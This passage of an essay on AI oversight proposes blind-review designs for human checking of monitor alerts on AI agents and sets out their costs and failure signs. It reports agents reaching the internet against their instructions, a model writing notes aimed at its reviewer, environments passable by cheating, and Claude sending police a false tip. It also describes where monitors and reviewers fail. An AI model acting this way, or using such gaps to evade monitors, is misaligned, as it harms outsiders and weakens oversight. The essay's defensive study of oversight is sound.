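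Anthropic explains there when a person gets an alert, but not whether that person sees the classifier's score, its reasons or only the transcript. For its internal coding agents, it refers readers to two fuller accounts, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and a risk report from August. It later clarified in the *Alignment Risk Update* that its red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

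Anthropic trains models on many practice tasks, called environments, and uses monitors to flag faulty ones, such as those a model can pass by cheating. Anthropic says that in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say why the reviewers were wrong. They may have become used to false alarms, or the faults may have been hard to see. They were also under pressure, because by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them.

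Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This will make reviewers uphold more correct flags, but probably more wrong ones too. To find out whether reviewers distrust the monitor or can't see the faults, the company could have people judge some environments without telling them which ones the monitor flagged. Stricter criteria would help if the problem is distrust, but reviewers who can't see the faults need better evidence or more time.

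### How transcripts differ from scans and claims

Radiologists in the German screening study typically took 30 seconds or less to read an examination, but a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours for an agent's transcript of 100,000 words. Unless the company can spend that long on a transcript, a person or a tool has to show the reviewer where to look.

Serious cases are also extremely rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. An automatic first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as severe. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken people about 1.5 million hours. Anthropic searched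 widely on purpose, so a monitor that covers only high-risk agents would find serious cases more often, and milder misbehaviour is presumably more common everywhere.

An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four incidents, because it left out some transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. People reviewing flags can't catch misbehaviour in transcripts that no monitor has scanned, however careful they are. This is presumably why monika_j and Hobbhahn put coverage first among the six claims about monitoring that they want independent evaluators to test at AI companies.

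Hospitals often learn later whether a patient had cancer, but it may never become clear how to interpret an AI agent's actions, even though they are usually on record from the start. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Claude had access by mistake. A month after disclosing the first three, Anthropic still did not know whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. To find out, it was rerunning the models in altered environments and inspecting their internal workings.

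An employee with ten minutes can't determine what an agent intended. It is better to ask reviewers what the agent did and whether its instructions allowed it, without requiring them to judge its intentions. An expert panel can check both answers against the logs, so the company can still measure its reviewers' accuracy.

A transcript also contains the agent's account of its behaviour, which may influence the reviewer. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Hiding the monitor's score doesn't prevent this kind of influence. The software could show the agent's actions before its explanations, so that the reviewer can judge the actions without being swayed by the explanations. Some forensic examiners study the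 crime-scene mark before the suspect's print for the same reason.

### A highlighted passage is also a flag

The usual way to make a long transcript manageable is to highlight suspicious-looking passages. But if only flagged transcripts have highlights, reviewers can tell which transcripts the monitor flagged, so hiding the score makes little difference. The highlights may even be more persuasive than the score, because they point to something specific that looks bad.

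Control transcripts, the unflagged ones mixed into the queue, therefore need highlights too. The table compares four ways to choose them.

| Source of the highlights | Does it hide the flag? | What reviewers may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's choices, in flagged transcripts only | No | Anything the monitor overlooked |
| The monitor's choices in flagged transcripts, random passages in controls | Only briefly | Anything the monitor overlooked |
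| The monitor's most suspicious passages in every transcript | Fairly well | Anything the monitor overlooked |
| A fixed rule in every transcript, such as each deleted file and each message to an outsider | Well | Misbehaviour that the rule doesn't cover, such as false claims about test results |

Highlighting random passages in unflagged control transcripts doesn't disguise them, because most of what an agent does is dull. If one transcript has a highlight on a changed password and the next has one on a list of file names, reviewers will soon recognise the controls. It works better to have the monitor highlight the most suspicious passages in every transcript, flagged or not. In a control, such a passage might show an agent retrying a failed login.

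The number of highlights can also reveal the flag. A monitor that marks everything it finds suspicious might mark eight passages in a flagged transcript and one in a control. The software should show the same number in each, say five of similar length, in the order they occurred. Putting the most suspicious passage first would influence reviewers, as the ranked lists influenced examiners in the fingerprint experiments.

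Even then, highlights in flagged transcripts will look worse on average, and reviewers will sometimes guess correctly which transcripts the monitor flagged. That is acceptable if they guess from the agent's behaviour, which they are supposed to judge, but it would be a problem if they could guess from the format.

A comment from the monitor such as "the agent deletes the log to hide its mistake" gives the reviewer a conclusion, so it can be hidden until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The reviewer needs a bare pointer, such as "Steps 412 to 418", from the start, because they might not find the passage in time without it.

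Reviewers who see the five worst moments of a harmless control transcript out of context may find them more alarming than they would have found the whole transcript. Telling reviewers that every transcript has five highlights, and that most highlights are harmless, should help. The agent's instructions should also appear beside the highlights, because deleting a log is innocent if the user asked for it.

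A reviewer who follows the monitor's highlights is only partly independent of it. Their verdict is evidence about whether the highlighted behaviour was bad, but they could easily miss something worse elsewhere in the transcript. To find out how often this happens, the company needs reviewers to read some transcripts without the monitor's highlights. They could use the fixed rule in the last row of the table instead, or highlights from a model made by another company.

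### Experiments on people checking a model's answers

A reviewer who sees the monitor's conclusion may miss its mistakes, even with time to check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in two experiments, and *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version, reported them again. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on what they already knew.

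In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each after chatting with a model. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. The second experiment was much more thorough. Each of 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they:

1. estimated how likely each answer was to be right
2. read GPT-4's answer and revised the estimate
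3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of the freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

| Experiment | Help from the model | People correct | Model alone correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chat | 69% | 75% |
| First | Chat and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Second | Its answer | 74% | 75% |
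| Second | Its answer and research questions | 73% | 75% |

No group did better than the model alone. The freelancers in the second experiment spent about 16 hours each on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without checking. The research questions didn't help either. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received them did slightly worse than the others, but there was no such difference in the second wave.

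The freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. The research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant accepted a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

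Reviewers of transcripts could make the same mistake. If the monitor flags an agent for trying to hide an error, a reviewer might search for signs of this, find a deleted file and stop. The agent may have been following an instruction to delete temporary files, given 300 steps earlier, where the reviewer had no reason to look.

A model that has misunderstood a case will probably be bad at highlighting the evidence against its own view. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which of GPT-4's research questions would probably lead a layperson towards the right answer. The experts judged that only 39 percent would on average, and 55 percent even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

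#### The condition that helped

Reading arguments for both answers made people in the first experiment more accurate when the model was wrong. The 2025 version reports this as the only exception to its null results. Even with both arguments, people were no more accurate than the model alone.

A monitor could offer something similar by writing the best innocent explanation of a transcript beside the most suspicious one. If it also did this for controls, the explanations would not reveal which transcripts were flagged, so reviewers could read them before judging. This would suit a queue in which most flags are false alarms, because the experiment found a benefit when the model was wrong. But nobody tested it on transcripts, and a persuasive innocent explanation could lead reviewers to excuse misbehaviour. The company should first try it on a random half of the queue.

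#### What the experiments leave open

Every participant in the second experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the results can't show whether people would have done better by researching first. Participants did give an estimate before they saw the answer, but they had almost nothing to base it on. On average, those without the research questions gave the correct answer the equivalent of a 54 percent chance, barely better than a coin toss. A company that wants a useful first verdict from reviewers has to give them time to examine the transcript first.

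Most of the participants were not experts, and the models date from 2023. Recchia and colleagues warn that the bias may be weaker when judges are experts or the task is easier. Engineers reviewing agents know more about software than the freelancers knew about surgery, and much of the evidence is already in the transcript. But an engineer reviewing an unfamiliar program may not be much better able to judge it than the freelancers were to judge surgery.

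Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants were most accurate when they didn't ask the chatbot anything. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy raises the score, but it doesn't check the model's answers to questions the person can't answer, and it will catch fewer mistakes as models improve.

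### Hiding which model is under review

Staff who review their own company's agents have a reason to hope the agents behaved well, since a serious finding could delay a launch or create work for colleagues. Recchia and colleagues mention such institutional incentives as one reason evaluators might believe a model too readily, but they did not test this.

The company can hide the model's name and version until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. This is most useful when a new version is close to release and the queue also contains transcripts from older versions or other companies' models. If every transcript comes from the same model, hiding the name has no effect. When agents work for individual employees, the software should also hide the employee's name, since a reviewer may be reluctant to report a friend's project.

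The name may also appear in the agent's instructions, file paths and error messages, where removing it could damage the evidence. The blinding index described earlier would measure how well the masking works.

The random split described earlier can also measure favouritism. Suppose reviewers dismiss 85 percent of flags on the new version when they can see which version it is and 78 percent when they can't, while their verdicts on the old version hardly change. Then they are probably favouring the new version. If the difference is negligible, there is little reason to keep hiding the version from reviewers.

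Hiding the model's identity loses little, because reviewers can usually judge whether an agent broke its instructions without knowing which model it was. Engineers need to know the version to fix the problem, but they can learn it after the verdict. Hiding it doesn't remove a reviewer's general loyalty to the company, so it is still useful to have outsiders judge a sample. Independent evaluators like those monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, who would work inside the developer, could do this.

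### The cost of delay

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

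The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A reviewer who saw only the tip would probably call it a clear violation, while one who also saw the instructions might blame whoever wrote them. In a case like this, two careful people can disagree about the verdict even if they agree on what happened.

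The tip did little harm because the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. But Anthropic had no control over the spam filter. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent weeks on it while Anthropic had the evidence that it was false.

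Anthropic's published account does not suggest that a flag sat unread in a queue, and blind review would add minutes or hours to a delay of 81 days, so the case is not an argument against blind review. It better supports wider monitoring and a deadline for telling outsiders. Anthropic took the more drastic step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

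The case also shows that a message can be urgent without looking suspicious. The message was polite and sent through a public form, so a monitor that looks for hacking might give it a low score, but it concerned a murder investigation and went to people outside the company. Whether an alert is treated as urgent should therefore depend on what could happen if nobody acts, as well as the score.

### A three-way design

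Different alerts call for different treatment, so the company can divide its reviews into three routes.

For **urgent alerts**, the employee on duty immediately sees the score, the monitor's reasons and the highlighted passage. An alert is urgent if an agent is still running outside its permitted limits, or if its actions have affected outsiders or can't easily be reversed. The employee has to stop the harm and tell whoever needs to know, and an independent verdict isn't worth the delay. Someone has to be available at night and at weekends because agents work then too.

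Automatic blocking can reduce the number of transcripts that take this route. If a classifier has stopped the action and ended the task, as Anthropic's does, the transcript can usually wait for blind review, unless the agent did something harmful before then.

**Reviewers first judge routine alerts blind.** The software mixes the alerts with controls and highlights the same number of passages in every transcript. The reviewer reads the agent's instructions, the highlighted passages and as much of the rest as they need, then records a verdict. Sequential reveal then works as described earlier, except that the software shows the model's identity along with the score and the monitor's comments. Reviewers give a reason whenever they disagree with the monitor.

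**A second person reviews a sample of the transcripts.** This person sees highlights chosen by the fixed rule, but never the score, the monitor's highlights or the first reviewer's verdict. Their verdicts show how much two people agree without the monitor's influence, and whether the first reviewer's final verdict moved towards the truth or only towards the score. The sample should include a few transcripts from the urgent route, because nobody else judges those blind.

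The company also needs a rule for acting on disagreements. If the second reader finds a serious problem that the first reviewer dismissed, a third person should look at the transcript that day. If the company used the sample only for monthly statistics, it would leave a known problem unresolved.

### What it costs

Suppose the monitor raises 200 alerts a day, 20 of them urgent, and each reading takes ten minutes.

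| | Readings a day | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent alerts | 20 | 3.3 |
| Routine alerts | 180 | 30 |
| Controls | 60 | 10 |
| Second readings | 24 | 4 |
| Total | 284 | 47.3 |
| Open review of the same 200 alerts | 200 | 33.3 |

The three-way design takes 14 more hours a day than open review, an increase of 42 percent. If each person can read transcripts for six hours a day, the company needs eight reviewers instead of six. Controls account for ten of the extra hours and second readings for the other four.

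These figures assume that the ten minutes include the reveal. If reviewers dismissed 160 of the 180 routine alerts and spent two more minutes on each of these disagreements, that would add over five hours. The company could save most of this time by asking for a response only when the score was high enough that a substantial risk remained after the reviewer's verdict. The second readings could also take longer, because the fixed rule may be a poorer guide than the monitor. At half an hour each, they would take 12 hours instead of four.

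Sixty controls don't hide the flags very well, because flagged transcripts would still make up three quarters of the blind queue. Using 180 controls would lower that share to half, but the review would then take about 67 hours in total, twice as long as open review.

The controls also can't prove that the monitor misses few bad transcripts. Even if none of the 1,200 controls from 20 working days were bad, as many as one in 400 unflagged transcripts could be. A company with 100,000 unflagged transcripts a day could be missing up to 250 bad ones each day. It takes less work to find the monitor's weaknesses by running it on staged transcripts with known faults, but this covers only the faults that someone thought to stage.

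Some of those staged transcripts could also replace controls in the queue. Six a day would give 120 in a month. If reviewers catch 80 percent of bad transcripts, that would be enough to estimate their catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

### When the additional work is worth it

The company should first run the random test described earlier, with the score visible on half of the routine alerts. Suppose 18 of the 180 routine alerts a day are real. If open reviewers wrongly dismiss six of them and reviewers using the blind procedure dismiss four, the blind procedure catches two more real cases a day for an additional 14 hours of work, or one for every seven hours. That is worth the time if the cases resemble the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, but not if they are agents that ignored a formatting rule.

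If the test shows that the blind procedure makes no difference, or that reviewers catch fewer real cases with it, open review would be the better choice for everyday decisions.

Even so, because of the incorporation bias described earlier, the company would need some blind verdicts if it used reviewers' decisions to retrain the monitor or to support public claims about it.

A company with this narrower aim could review only a random quarter of the routine alerts blind and the rest openly, with controls and second readings reduced in proportion. Reviewers would do 221 readings a day, which would take about 37 hours, less than four hours more than open review. But the 135 routine alerts reviewed openly would have no protection against automation bias or habitual dismissal.

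### Signs that the design is failing

Most failures would be visible in records that the company already keeps.

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Reviewers guess which transcripts the monitor flagged much more accurately than the 75 percent they would get by always answering "flagged" | The highlights or the choice of controls give the flag away |
| Reviewers miss many staged bad transcripts | They are rushing, or ten minutes is too short |
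| Final verdicts nearly always follow the score, and the written reasons mention little else | The reveal is undoing the independent verdict |
| Second readers often disagree with first verdicts | The rules for agents are unclear, or the two sets of highlights lead to different passages |
| Urgent alerts rise from 20 to 60 a day without more serious incidents | Staff are using the urgent route to avoid blind review |
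| Routine alerts wait for days | There are too few reviewers, or too many false alarms |

A backlog is probably the most dangerous of these, because nobody can act on an alert they haven't read. If flags rose to 300 a day in the same proportions, the full design would take 71 hours of review a day. A company with only 47 hours of reviewer time a day would fall another 24 hours behind every day, and its staff would be under pressure to dismiss flags quickly. It should switch most of the routine alerts to open review and keep the smaller blind sample until it has hired more people or made the monitor more accurate.
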